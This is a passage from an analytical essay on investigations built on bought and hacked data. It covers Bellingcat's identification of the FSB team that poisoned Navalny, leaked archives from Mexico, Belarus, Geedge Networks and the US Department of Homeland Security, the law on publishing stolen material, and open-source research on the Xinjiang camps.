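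Andrey Zakharov, a journalist who studies the trade, says in Mediazona's *State of Probiv* (2025) that there is also a more exclusive market for banks, corporate security departments and private detectives. Its services include direct access to confidential government systems, which corrupt officials sell. Zakharov once tested the public market on himself, paying about 2,000 roubles for his passport file and less than 10,000 for his and a relative's phone records. The records were accurate and included their near-exact locations.

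Verstka collected these prices, in roubles, from people in the trade:

| Record | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a phone number | 1,300–4,000 | From 8,500 |
| One month of call and message logs | Up to 30,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| Passport details | About 1,400 | 9,500, sometimes 23,000 |
| Border crossings, from security service records | 2,500 | Up to 33,000 |
| A company's financial transactions | About 4,500 | From 6,500 |
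| Property ownership | 2,000 | 2,500 |

Prices rose as the authorities prosecuted more sellers, and they rose most for records that only a few officials can look up. Even so, a month of someone's call records cost at most about $1,800 in 2025.

### How Bellingcat found the men who followed Navalny

On 20 August 2020 Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, fell into a coma on a flight from the Siberian city of Tomsk to Moscow. The pilot landed at Omsk, and two days later Navalny's family and supporters got him to a hospital in Berlin. Several European laboratories and the international chemical weapons watchdog identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Russia denied responsibility and declined to open a formal investigation. On 14 December Bellingcat and the Russian outlet The Insider, working with *Der Spiegel*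 and CNN, named eight officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

Grozev started with the call records of two executives at SC Signal, which he had from earlier work. Signal, a Moscow institute, officially developed sports drinks, but Bellingcat had linked it to nerve-agent research. Its scientists had been in contact with military intelligence around earlier poisonings, so he looked for a similar surge before August 2020. He found none, but calls between Signal and numbers linked to the FSB had risen sharply in the week from 29 June, peaking on 6 July. Grozev found names for many of the numbers using GetContact, an app that pools its users' address books. One person who had called Signal's director appeared there as "Alexey Podlipki FSB".

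Grozev knew of nothing that had happened on 6 July, so in mid-November he asked Navalny. Navalny told him that his wife, Yulia, had suddenly fallen ill that day while they were on holiday in Kaliningrad. Grozev had picked out the date before he heard of the illness, which makes the match more persuasive than if he had worked backwards from it. It is still weak evidence of a poisoning, because she did not see a doctor, and asking people about a particular day may remind them of an ailment they would otherwise have forgotten.

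The investigators then searched passenger lists. Grozev guessed that anyone following Navalny would avoid his flights and take others to the same city. They looked for people who had flown from Moscow to Novosibirsk, Navalny's first stop, on 13 or 14 August and had tickets from Tomsk to Moscow for 20 or 21 August. They found Aleksey Frolov, who had flown out a day before Navalny and never used his ticket home. Two other men, Ivan Spiridonov and Vladimir Panyaev, were on the same return booking. Frolov and Spiridonov had no tax numbers, cars or registered addresses. Panyaev was using his real name, and a GetContact user had saved his number under "FSB".

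The overlap in August proves little by itself, since the investigators had searched for exactly that itinerary. Panyaev's earlier trips are stronger evidence because the investigators did not use them in the search. He and Frolov were in Kaliningrad in July 2020 and in Chelyabinsk in April 2017 at the same times as Navalny. They also went to Astrakhan in April 2017. Navalny had a ticket there too, and cancelled only because an attacker had thrown a corrosive antiseptic in his face. Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020) counts 37 trips by members of the unit to places that Navalny visited between 2017 and 2020.

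One of Panyaev's companions on a flight in 2017 was Aleksey Alexandrov, whose date of birth was 16 June 1981. Frolov's was 16 June 1980, and the maiden name of Alexandrov's wife was Frolova. These details suggested that Frolov was Alexandrov's alias, and his phone records confirmed it. He had booked no trip to Siberia under his own name, yet on 14 August his phone connected to a mast near the hotels that Navalny's team used in Novosibirsk. At 12.48 a.m. on 20 August it connected to another in central Tomsk, a short drive from Navalny's hotel. It was on for about a second that time and exchanged a single byte of data with the network. Alexandrov seems to have been using a spare phone and to have switched on his own by mistake.

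Other officers created their cover identities similarly, keeping their first names and birthdays, changing their birth years by one and usually taking the maiden name of a wife or girlfriend. Call logs and old flight bookings led investigators to the rest of the team.

| Officer and cover name | How the investigators found him | What tied him to the events of August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksey Alexandrov ("Frolov") | Flight with Panyaev in 2017; near-identical date of birth | His phone's location in Novosibirsk and Tomsk |
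| Vladimir Panyaev | Same booking as "Frolov" | Flew to Novosibirsk under his own name |
| Ivan Osipov ("Spiridonov") | Same booking; date of birth one year out | Flew to Novosibirsk under his cover name |
| Stanislav Makshakov | Calls with Signal and Alexandrov; parking payments for his car | Calls and texts with the team and its superiors before and after the poisoning |
| Oleg Tayakin ("Tarasov") | Flight with Alexandrov in 2014 | Four conversations with Makshakov minutes before Alexandrov's phone came on in Tomsk |
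| Mikhail Shvets ("Stepanov") | Calls with Alexandrov; car registered at an FSB base | Calls with the travellers before they left; night-time texts with Makshakov |
| Konstantin Kudryavtsev ("Sokolov") | Flights with Alexandrov in 2014 and Tayakin in 2015 | Spent less than ten hours in Omsk on 25 August, when Navalny's clothes were still there |
| Alexey Krivoshchekov | Colleagues' call logs | Texted Makshakov at the minute Navalny came down to the hotel lobby to leave |

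The case is strongest against the three who travelled to Siberia when Navalny did. The case against the others rests mainly on the timing of calls, and nobody outside the FSB knew what was said in them. Four of the eight had trained as doctors or in chemical warfare before joining the unit, and a fifth, Makshakov, had worked at an institute that developed nerve agents. Bellingcat argued that a team sent only to watch Navalny would not have needed such skills and would have done better to fly with him.

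Daily Sabah noted that the investigators did not establish any direct contact between Navalny and the men they named. The records also could not show how anyone gave him the poison. Bellingcat wrote that its data strongly suggested an order from the top of the Kremlin, but the calls it described go no higher than Vladimir Bogdanov, an FSB general whose link to President Putin is the FSB's chain of command.

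Some of the best evidence came after the team identified the officers. Navalny phoned Kudryavtsev, pretending to be an aide to the head of Russia's Security Council, and recorded him describing how he had cleaned Navalny's clothes, especially the underpants. The FSB called the recording a fake. Putin dismissed the investigation as an American smear, according to Deutsche Welle's *Bellingcat on Navalny* (2020). But he also said publicly that the security services should of course be watching Navalny, which made the 37 trips harder to explain as coincidence.

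### Checks against forged records

A dealer who sells stolen records may also sell false ones, and Russian counterintelligence has good reason to supply them. Grozev told Meduza that one passenger list he bought had 177 names, while a copy from another source had 179, and the two missing passengers were the most interesting. He therefore bought from many dealers, using ten to buy ten phone records, and did not tell them what he was looking for. He also distrusted orders that arrived unusually fast or slowly, because the timing could mean that a rival agency was behind the sale.

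Bellingcat compared newly purchased data with dozens of databases that had leaked years earlier. If somebody copied a vehicle register in 2013, the FSB could not alter that copy in 2020. The investigators found no contradictions between the old and new data.

These checks verify some parts of the story better than others. An old register can confirm an officer's date of birth or address, but not a phone call in August 2020. Buying from ten dealers guards against one dishonest dealer, but would not help if all ten drew on a phone company database that someone had already altered. Comparing the records with one another is a better check on the calls. By the time he published, Grozev had call logs for another 10 to 15 numbers, and a forger would have had to make them fit both the flight bookings and Navalny's own movements, including a trip to Kaliningrad whose significance nobody had yet noticed.

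### Whether the sellers count as insiders

No one is known to have leaked from inside the FSB team, but the investigation still needed people with authorised access to state and company databases. According to Meduza's *Russian officials investigate the cop who allegedly leaked the flight data* (2021), detectives examined queries to a police database of long-distance travel and identified Kirill Chuprov, a police lieutenant in Samara. Meduza's *St. Petersburg police officer under investigation for allegedly selling flight data* (2021) reports that investigators in St Petersburg accused another officer of looking up Navalny's flight in early September 2020 and selling the passengers' data. If the accusations are true, both officers sold records, which is the third level in the ranking of insider contributions.

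The investigation therefore needed insiders by both the strict and the looser standard, because the sellers broke the rules willingly, even if they had no wish to expose the FSB. Bellingcat could not have used the officers' own mistakes, such as Alexandrov's phone and Shvets's car registration, without the stolen records.

Yet the case differs from a leak, because a leaker has to know a secret and want it to come out. The police officers only needed access to flight records, and probably had no idea what the passenger list would reveal. The FSB could therefore have lost the secret through someone in a distant police station even if its whole team was loyal. Grozev suggested to Deutsche Welle that the team's isolation had made matters worse, because few colleagues knew it existed, which limited its ability to have its data deleted.

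### Paying for stolen personal data

The investigation set off a public debate about whether journalists should buy such records, according to *Exposing the Navalny Poisoning*, a page from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). One objection is that buyers fund a trade that harms ordinary people. Mediazona reported on a stalker who tracked his victim using the same police travel database that Bellingcat's investigation relied on. Carnegie India (2026) describes how leaked data help phone scammers frighten their victims, and cites an estimate by the state-owned bank Sberbank that such scammers stole at least 295 billion roubles in 2024. Nobody has shown how much of this theft began with a probiv purchase.

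The purchases also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Everyone on a passenger list loses some privacy when a journalist buys it, and a call log includes the officer's relatives and friends.

Grozev told Meduza that he struggled with these questions. He argued that the public interest outweighed the harm because the records exposed a secret unit that hunted the Kremlin's opponents, and because the authorities who should have investigated could not or would not. He compared his work to an ambulance that society allows to speed. He said he had identified 15 members of the unit but named only the eight for whose actions he could find no innocent explanation. His wife thought it wrong to publish the personal details of people who were just doing their jobs, but he replied that taking part was always a choice.

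The argument from necessity is strong here, because no country was investigating the poisoning and a Russian inquiry would have had to investigate the FSB. The ambulance comparison is weaker, because the law sets out which vehicles may speed and when, whereas Grozev decided for himself that this was an emergency. Restrictions on Bellingcat's funding kept it from paying for the records, so Grozev used his own money. Meduza estimated that an investigation of this kind could cost up to a million roubles, then about $13,600. That is a small sum compared with the whole trade, but any buyer could offer the same defence.

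The sellers ran the greatest risk. Chuprov was under house arrest two weeks after publication, and RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that both police officers could face ten years in prison. They had chosen to break the law, but a clerk who sells through a reseller may not know that the buyer is investigating the FSB, and so cannot weigh the danger. Several dealers cut off contact with Bellingcat after the story came out. Grozev said his team would make sure they were all right, but it could hardly do the same for a clerk further down the chain whom it didn't know.

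## Hacked archives: from intrusion to publication

Bellingcat had to decide whose records to buy, but hackers rarely need to be so selective. Once inside a computer system, they can copy everything within reach and leave other people to work out what it contains. Most of the resulting archive is usually dull, but it may contain information nobody had thought to look for. It may also contain the medical notes and private messages of people who did nothing wrong.

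### From the intruder to the reader

An intruder gets into a system, finds the machines that hold useful files and copies the files, preferably before anyone notices. Hacktivists who then post the files in their own names risk arrest, and a newspaper may ignore a stranger who offers it stolen data. Distributed Denial of Secrets, or DDoSecrets, acts as a go-between. It says that it doesn't hack anyone, and that it accepts an archive if the contents are in the public interest and there is a reasonable initial case that they are genuine.

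DDoSecrets lets anyone download some archives and gives others only to journalists and researchers who ask. The choice depends mostly on how much private information the files contain. In 2021 DDoSecrets restricted data from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, because the files included passwords and private messages. In 2023 it restricted a copy of the US government's no-fly list.

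DDoSecrets' best-known open release is BlueLeaks, 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 American police bodies, which it published in June 2020 during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Reporters used the files to show that a police intelligence centre in northern California had circulated lists of planned protests, including peaceful ones. Emma Best, a co-founder, told WIRED at the time that the group had spent about a week removing more than 50 gigabytes of material on crime victims, children and others, and had probably missed some. A small team cannot read that much in a week, so opening such a large archive to everyone involves some guesswork about what is in it.

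Before anyone can search an archive properly, somebody has to turn it into text. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues) describes doing this with files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship software. The researchers' program identified each file's type, unpacked compressed folders, including nested ones, extracted words from images and went through past versions of the company's source code. It then searched for text formatted like a domain name and found 14.4 million candidates. Some were only the names of software files, so the researchers checked which ones existed on the internet, and 6.9 million did. The program couldn't read PDFs, so it will have missed some domains.

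The files can be dangerous to open. In *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Wu advises readers to use an isolated machine with no internet connection, in case the archive contains malicious software. Studying the files is also slow. Wu reports that InterSecLab, a research group, and its partners spent nine months indexing, translating and interpreting the Geedge files.

Reporters then look for stories, mostly by searching for names and phrases they already know, so they tend to find wrongdoing that somebody already suspects. A search for a company's name will find its contracts, but reporters can only run that search if they have heard of the company.

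### The Mexican army's emails

In September 2022 a hacktivist group called Guacamaya released about ten terabytes of emails and documents from the armed forces and police of several Latin American countries. Roughly six terabytes came from Mexico's defence ministry, which runs the army. DDoSecrets gave the Mexican files only to journalists and researchers.

The first big story from the files was that an air ambulance had taken President Andrés Manuel López Obrador to hospital with heart trouble in January 2022. He confirmed both the hack and the illness the morning after the report, which was good evidence that the archive was genuine. The illness itself was not wrongdoing, but other files were more serious, including military intelligence reports about a soldier who sold grenades to criminals.

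The most important finding concerned Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. López Obrador had promised that his government would not spy on its critics. In October 2022, R3D, a Mexican digital-rights group, and several partners reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of two journalists and the human rights defender Raymundo Ramos between 2019 and 2021. All three had worked on abuses by the armed forces. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phones and confirmed the infections.

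Testing a phone can show that it had spyware on it, but rarely who put it there. The hacked emails pointed to the Mexican army as a buyer. In 2019 the army had arranged to pay the company Comercializadora Antsua for a "remote monitoring" service, and Antsua represented NSO Group in dealings with the Mexican military. Reporters understood the contract's significance only because they already knew about Antsua's link to NSO.

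A contract doesn't prove that the army infected those three phones. Better evidence came in March 2023, when the same groups published a military intelligence report from September 2020. It recounted Ramos's private conversations with journalists about a shooting in the border city of Nuevo Laredo, in which soldiers allegedly executed civilians. Citizen Lab had dated infections of his phone to the same few days. López Obrador said the army did intelligence work, not spying. R3D replied that the army has no legal power to intercept civilians' communications.

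This case exposed wrongdoing more clearly than the others here. Investigators needed the emails in the archive to establish who had paid, and the phones to establish that Pegasus had reached Ramos's.

### The Belarusian interior ministry

The Cyber Partisans are an anonymous group of Belarusian hacktivists that formed in September 2020, after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won an election and his police beat and detained thousands of protesters. In the summer of 2021, the group announced that it had copied databases from the interior ministry. The databases included passport records, police personnel files, emergency calls and recordings from phones the ministry had tapped.

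BYPOL, an organisation of former police officers who had broken with Lukashenko, helped the hackers understand how the ministry organised its data. The help mattered because police databases are full of abbreviations and codes that outsiders can easily misread.

Some of the recordings the group released captured police officials discussing the use of force against protesters. Mortality records suggested that Covid-19 had killed thousands more Belarusians than the government admitted. The recordings are the stronger evidence of wrongdoing because the officials incriminated themselves. A death count can show that more people died than in a normal year, but it can't establish each person's cause of death.

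The Partisans withheld much of the data from publication and searched it on behalf of journalists. In 2022 Bellingcat used Belarusian border records from the group to help unmask a Russian spy who had posed as a jewellery designer in Naples and befriended NATO staff. She had crossed the border on a passport whose number was close to those of known military intelligence officers. The hackers could not have known when they copied the database that it would help identify her.

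The group is also a combatant of sorts. In January 2022 it disrupted the state railway's computers to hinder Russian troop movements before the invasion of Ukraine. Readers therefore have reason to ask what it has left out of the material it publishes, and they cannot check while it controls the database.

### The Geedge Networks files

Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall of internet censorship, founded Geedge in 2018. On 11 September 2025 the collective Enlace Hacktivista published 572 GiB of files from the company and a related state laboratory. About four-fifths of that is a store of software packages, so there is much less to read than the size suggests. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* reports that investigators reviewed about 100,000 documents, which leaked in 2024. A few organisations therefore had them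 for months before the public did.

The documents showed that Geedge had supplied the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with equipment that can block websites, cut off the internet and locate individual users. In Myanmar, it helped the junta that seized power in 2021 block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Geedge staff in China managed customers' systems remotely. InterSecLab also found that the company shared data about foreign internet users with students at the laboratory. According to the files, Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar, had installed the equipment. Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

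A domain on the list of 6.9 million isn't necessarily blocked. Actual blocklists are rare in the archive, and some of the domains come from ordinary rankings of popular sites. Sheffey and colleagues therefore tested the domains from inside China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria, 25 times each. About 319,000, fewer than one in twenty, were blocked in at least one of those countries. Of these, 298,955 were missing from both of the lists that censorship researchers usually rely on.

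The Geedge list is nearly seven times as long as the larger of the two standard ones, a ranking of a million popular sites, so it would turn up many new blocked sites even if somebody had compiled it at random. The share of each list that is blocked is a fairer comparison. In China, 3.2 per cent of the Geedge domains were blocked, compared with 0.8 per cent of the popular sites, so there the files do point towards censored material. In Pakistan the shares were 1.6 per cent and 1.9 per cent, so a researcher looking for blocked sites would have done slightly better with the popularity ranking. The tests also cannot show whether Geedge's equipment or somebody else's did the blocking.

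Whether the archive exposed wrongdoing depends on whether the standard is legal or moral. Selling censorship equipment to a foreign government may be legal in both China and the customer's country. But the junta used internet shutdowns to hide the killing of civilians, and a company that secretly helps such a government control the internet shares some of the blame. There is strong evidence of what Geedge built and for whom, but weaker evidence of how each government used it.

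### The two Homeland Security releases

On 1 March 2026 DDoSecrets published two files about companies that deal with the US Department of Homeland Security. A group calling itself the Department of Peace claimed to have obtained the files by hacking, and said it did so because of the killings of Alex Pretti and Renée Good in Minneapolis. According to the group's statement in TechRepublic's *Hacktivists Claim DHS Breach, Leak 6,600+ ICE Contractor Records* (2026), the files covered organisations that had applied for contracts with Homeland Security, though some reports described them as records of 6,681 contractors for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Only one of the two files was limited to organisations that had won contracts. Homeland Security is also responsible for airport security and disaster relief, so a company in the files may have nothing to do with immigration.

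Micah Lee, a security researcher, made the files searchable the same day. The largest contract was worth $70 million and ran from 2017 to 2022, according to *Why hack the DHS?* (Lee, 2026). A large contract isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and American agencies already publish most of their contracts. The files added phone numbers, tax numbers and some internal comments to what was already public. TechRepublic could not rule out that someone had compiled the records from online sources, and the department had not confirmed a breach.

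The group's second release, which DDoSecrets called Icepick, came on 28 October and was far more sensitive. *DHS leak* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it contains the names, job titles, phone numbers and offices of more than 41,000 employees and contractors, and that the records run to 19 August. Estimates of the share of the workforce it covers range from a seventh to a fifth. The counts for ICE also vary, from nearly 6,600 to about 10,000, apparently because the lower one leaves out the agency's investigative arm.

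This time reporters could show that much of the data was real. In Reuters's *Leak website releases data on tens of thousands of DHS employees*, Satter and Vicens (2026) matched six people in the data to other records and phoned three more, who confirmed their details. The Washington Post's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026) reports that current and former officials vouched for the database. Several officers the newspaper reached through the leaked contact details said the department had not yet told them about the breach.

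The most revealing records cover more than 55,000 "permission groups", which control who may use which internal system. TechSpot's *Hackers leak details of 41,000 Homeland Security employees* (2026) summarises what WIRED found in them. Group names refer to wiretap programmes and tools for extracting data from seized phones. More than 200 accounts at Customs and Border Protection belong to a group for a face-recognition app. Another group refers to Keyhole, an undercover operation that, according to court filings, funded surveillance of protest groups in Minneapolis.

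The court filings had already revealed the surveillance of protesters, which may well be wrongdoing. The archive added the names of people who appear to be connected with it. An access permission shows only that someone could open a system, and agencies may lawfully run undercover operations. Unicorn Riot's *'Icepick' Leak Exposes Thousands of Homeland Security Personnel, Groups and More* reports that both agents who shot Pretti appear in the data, but reporters had already identified them. In its first days, the October release exposed a good deal of secret organisation but no clear new abuse.

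Hacked data may also help people obtain further records. In *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (Starks, 2026), Ryan Shapiro, who runs the transparency group Property of the People, says that an email address or phone number often decides whether a Freedom of Information request succeeds. COINTELPRO became public in much the same way, after Carl Stern got a name to ask for from a stolen routing slip.

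### How much the hackers owed to insiders

| Archive | Who took the files | Possible contribution from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican army | Guacamaya | No known helper, but auditors had warned of weak computer security |
| Belarusian interior ministry | Cyber Partisans | Former police officers explained the databases |
| Geedge Networks | Unknown | Anything from nothing to a deliberate leak |
| Homeland Security, March and October | Department of Peace, by its own account | No known helper; a careless mistake is possible |

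None of these disclosures clearly meets the strict standard, which rules out even careless mistakes. Guacamaya and the Department of Peace probably meet the looser standard, since nobody has found a willing helper, though hackers would want to hide one. The Department of Peace says it took the October data from the targeted department's login service, supplied by the company Okta. Okta replied that it had no evidence that its own systems were compromised. Both statements could be true, because an intruder can get into one customer's account without breaching Okta itself.

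The Belarusian case is hard to classify. BYPOL's officers had left the police and no longer had authorised access when they helped, so they were not insiders, but they knew how the databases worked only because they had served in the police. Without such departures, a ministry would be harder to hack in this way, or at least its files would be harder to understand.

TechRepublic's *Leaked Data Exposes Thousands of Border Patrol, ICE Agents* (2026) reports that a whistleblower in the same department disclosed the details of about 4,500 immigration staff in January 2026. In the October release, nine months later, hackers published the same sort of information about nine times as many people. In this rough comparison, outsiders exposed more of a staff list than an insider had. The same may not be true of other records, because outsiders can recognise a staff list without understanding the agency's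 work.

### Publishing what someone else stole

Breaking into a government's computers is a crime almost everywhere, but American law is unusually permissive about publishing what somebody else took. The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2001. During a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call in which one union official told another that they might have to "blow off" the front porches of school board members. Someone left the tape in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union. He passed it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it.

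The court held, by six votes to three, that the First Amendment protected the broadcast. Vopper had played no part in the recording, he had obtained the tape lawfully and it concerned a matter of public importance. But two of the six justices, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, agreed only on narrower grounds. They stressed that the officials had talked of violence and so had little legitimate claim to privacy. The dissenters argued that people would speak less freely on the phone if anyone could publish an illegally recorded call. Hacked archives raise the same worry. Officials who expect a hack may write less down, which would leave less for even an honest inquiry to find.

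In 2019 a federal judge applied *Bartnicki* to hacked files when he dismissed the Democratic National Committee's lawsuit against WikiLeaks, which had published emails that Russian agents stole from the party. He held that a publisher that took no part in the theft may publish stolen documents, even if it knows they were stolen.

That protection doesn't cover the hacker or anyone who helps with the hack. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it extends to defence secrets. Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose such secrets, so his case didn't settle the question. A court might well protect the publication of one part of an archive and not another, because it is much easier to show a public interest in an army's spyware contract than in a clerk's phone number.

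The case of maia arson crimew, the Swiss hacker who built the search tool for the October data, involves both hacking and publishing. In March 2021 a grand jury in Seattle indicted crimew on charges that included conspiracy, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors alleged that crimew broke into a series of companies and public bodies and then posted their files online. They called this theft and fraud, not protected speech. Switzerland does not extradite its own citizens without their consent, and no trial has tested the allegations. If they are true, *Bartnicki* would not protect crimew, because Vopper had not made the recording he broadcast. Building a search tool for data that others took is much closer to what Vopper did.

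Governments can also target the files instead of the publisher. In July 2020 German authorities, acting on an American request, seized the server from which DDoSecrets was distributing BlueLeaks. About two weeks had passed since publication and many people already had copies, so the seizure did little to keep the files secret. Best now calls the BlueLeaks investigation "failed". After the October 2026 release, the Department of Homeland Security filed a takedown notice within a day. Constantin reports that by then the search site was offline and the social network Bluesky was blocking links to it. This makes the data harder for casual readers to find but doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

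### The danger to people named in the files

John Sandweg, a former acting director of ICE, told The Washington Post that the October release was a "nightmare scenario" that put officers in great danger and could jeopardize investigations of gangs and drug cartels. Tech Times' *41,000 US Homeland Security Workers Exposed in Major Hack* (2026) reports that Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, also warned of the risk to agents. The department says people have already assaulted, stalked and threatened its officers. Some officials called the exposure unprecedented. It was larger and more current than the departmental staff directory that hackers published in 2016, which Fortune (2016) noted seemed to be several years out of date.

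Ryan Ottignon, a journalist who worked on the search tool, rejected the charge of exposing officials for its own sake. In NPR's *Hackers expose the identities of more than 40,000 DHS employees* (2026), he argued that agents who go into cities masked and in plain clothes and mistreat people there should not be able to hide who they are. Best said the release was not an indiscriminate directory, because it identified many of the people who shape the department's policy and operations.

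Ottignon's argument is a good one for agents who use force in the street, but it doesn't cover everyone in the archive. About 6,200 of the records belong to the agency that handles applications for visas and citizenship, and nearly 1,000 to one that protects computer networks. More than half of the people in the second group are contractors. An investigator who works undercover against a drug cartel may have nothing to do with deportations and be in more danger than any of them. The hackers' own statement doesn't help the case for accountability either, because it sounds more like retaliation than oversight. They wrote, "This is what happens to ICE when you do that," referring to the homeland security secretary's promise of tougher enforcement.

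It would have been safer for DDoSecrets to give the files only to journalists, as it had done with the Mexican army's files. Reporters could have studied the permission groups and named senior officials while keeping junior staff's phone numbers private. But someone whom a masked agent had pushed to the ground could not have looked the agent up, and DDoSecrets would have had to decide who counts as a journalist. Still, of the five archives described here, the restricted Mexican one produced the strongest evidence of wrongdoing, and the two open American ones produced the least. Five archives are too few to establish a rule, but they don't suggest that an archive must be open to everyone before it can expose abuse.

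Ordinary people can appear in these files too. Sheffey and colleagues justify using the Geedge archive by arguing that the public interest outweighs the company's intellectual property and that the files were already public. The first argument is persuasive, but the main concern is privacy. Some of the company's lists of domains seem to come from taps on internet traffic, so they reflect what people in Ethiopia and elsewhere looked at. The study published no one's browsing history, and a list of domains reveals little about any one person. Researchers who go further into the archive will need a stronger justification than that the files were already public.

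### When the hacker may be a government

In 2016 an online persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker and released files from the Democratic Party. American prosecutors later charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with the hack and said the officers had invented Guccifer 2.0. In 2024 someone using the name Robert offered American reporters internal files from Donald Trump's campaign, including a dossier on his running mate, JD Vance. Prosecutors attributed that hack to Iran. Politico, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* declined to publish the dossier, but the journalist Ken Klippenstein published it, arguing that voters could judge it for themselves.

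The best argument for publishing hacked material is that a true document remains true whoever stole it. A newspaper that refused to print proof of torture because a rival state had supplied it would be protecting the torturers. The argument against is that a state can mislead the public using only genuine files, because it chooses whom to hack and when to release what it finds, and it never releases its own files. Publishing a whole archive makes it harder to hide the awkward parts, but the public still sees only documents from the targets the state chose.

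News organisations can treat cases differently. The Vance dossier consisted largely of information that was already public, so readers lost little when newspapers held it back, and printing it would have rewarded the hackers. Evidence that an army spied on people investigating its killings is worth publishing even if the source is hostile, as long as the reporters tell readers what they suspect about the source. DDoSecrets' two tests, public interest and apparent authenticity, would not exclude files supplied by a government, because both concern the files and not the sender.

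No public evidence links a state to any of the archives described here, but a hacker's claim to be a hacktivist is not evidence against state involvement. The Geedge files are the hardest to judge. They embarrassed China and were useful to its rivals; DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund the study of the domains. This is not evidence that the United States took the files, because a disgruntled engineer or an independent hacktivist could have caused the same embarrassment.

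## Xinjiang: what each kind of source revealed

The hacked archives described so far came from different governments, so it is hard to tell whether one revealed more than another because of the hack itself or because of what the government was hiding. China's mass detention of Uyghurs allows a fairer comparison, because satellite images, public documents, leaks and a hack have all revealed something about the same camps. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang held hundreds of thousands of people, and probably more than a million, in these camps without trial. Most were Uyghurs, and the rest came mainly from other Muslim minorities such as the Kazakhs.

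### How outsiders found the camps

Local governments in Xinjiang had spent almost a year advertising for companies to build the camps when, in February 2018, China's consul general in Kazakhstan, Zhang Wei, dismissed a report about them. He said "we do not have such an idea in China". In *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*, Zenz (2018) gathered 73 construction and procurement notices. They were worth about 680 million yuan, or $108 million, and nearly all dated from March 2017 or later. The local governments sought perimeter walls, barbed wire, watchtowers and guard rooms for armed police.

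Reporters at the news agency AFP then went through more than 1,500 tenders, budgets and work reports and counted at least 181 camps. Hong Kong Free Press' *Tear gas, Tasers and textbooks* (2018) reported that a department that ran camps in Hotan prefecture had bought 2,768 police batons, 550 electric cattle prods and 1,367 pairs of handcuffs. One document quoted Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party's chief in Xinjiang from 2016 to 2021, who wanted the centres "defended like a prison". South China Morning Post's *China calls Xinjiang camps training centres, but government's own documents say otherwise* reported that one county's 2019 budget listed 212 teaching staff at its centres and more than twice as many guards.

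Outsiders also used tenders to find individual camps on satellite images, but by 2018 they had located only a few dozen. The architect Alison Killing found a quicker way. *Interrogating China's "Google Maps" to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers* describes how she looked up known camps on the Chinese map service Baidu and found a blank grey tile covering each one. With the journalist Megha Rajagopalan and the programmer Christo Buschek, she set out to check the other blank tiles. There were more than five million, because Baidu also hid industrial plants and firing ranges. The team kept only those near towns and main roads, where a camp could get electricity and staff, which left about 50,000. Killing then checked these places on uncensored images from other providers, looking for features she had seen at the known camps, such as high walls, guard towers and barbed-wire pens in the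 courtyards.

BuzzFeed News' *Built To Last* (2020) identified 268 compounds built since 2017. Tenders, academic research or visits by journalists supported 92 of these identifications, while satellite images were the only evidence for the other 176. Guard towers were visible at 121 compounds.

Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), including Nathan Ruser, who had spotted military bases on Strava's map as a student, looked for detention sites in images taken at night. *Night images reveal new detention sites in Xinjiang* (2020) describes how they searched for new clusters of light, especially in thinly populated areas. They listed more than 380 suspected facilities, and DW reports that at least 61 had new construction between July 2019 and July 2020. ASPI's list is closer to BuzzFeed's than the totals suggest, because many of BuzzFeed's compounds contained two or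 three facilities. Both lists have far fewer sites than the 1,200 camps that Zenz's work had suggested. Either that estimate was too high or the searches missed many camps in converted schools, which can look like ordinary schools from above.

Satellite images were especially useful for checking officials' claims about current conditions. In December 2019 Shohrat Zakir, the governor of Xinjiang, announced that the "trainees" had all graduated. Builders were then finishing a compound in Shufu county, near Kashgar, on land that had been fields in March. BuzzFeed estimated that it had room for about 10,500 people behind walls nearly six metres high. But the images could not show how many people were inside, or whether the compound was a camp or an ordinary prison.

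Finding the sites required no insider, even by the strict standard. Chinese law generally requires officials to publish tenders, so the clerks who posted them were probably just doing their jobs. Whoever blanked out the camps on Baidu was presumably following orders too, and left a trace by doing so. But the best-known estimate of how many people the camps held depended partly on an insider. In 2018 Zenz put the number between several hundred thousand and just over a million, and he took the higher figure from a leaked police document.

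### What the internal documents added

The table shows what was new in each of the eight publications that Zenz lists, with the two instalments of the Xinjiang Papers in one row.

| Publication | Source | Level of government | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Papers, 2019 and 2021 | Anonymous source in Xinjiang, through intermediaries | Central and regional | Speeches by President Xi Jinping; the punishment of officials who held back |
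| China Cables, 2019 | Anonymous source in Xinjiang, through the exiled Uyghur Asiye Abdulaheb | Regional | Rules for running the camps; police bulletins |
| Xinjiang QQ Files, 2019 | Local governments' chat groups, without hacking | Townships and villages | Who was in detention, household by household |
| Karakax List, 2020 | Anonymous source in Xinjiang, through Abdulaheb | One county | Reasons for interning and releasing people |
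| Urumqi police database, 2021 | Unknown | City and neighbourhood police | Everyday surveillance |
| Nankai Report, 2021 | A university's own publication | None (academic) | A defence of the camps and of sending Uyghur workers to other provinces |
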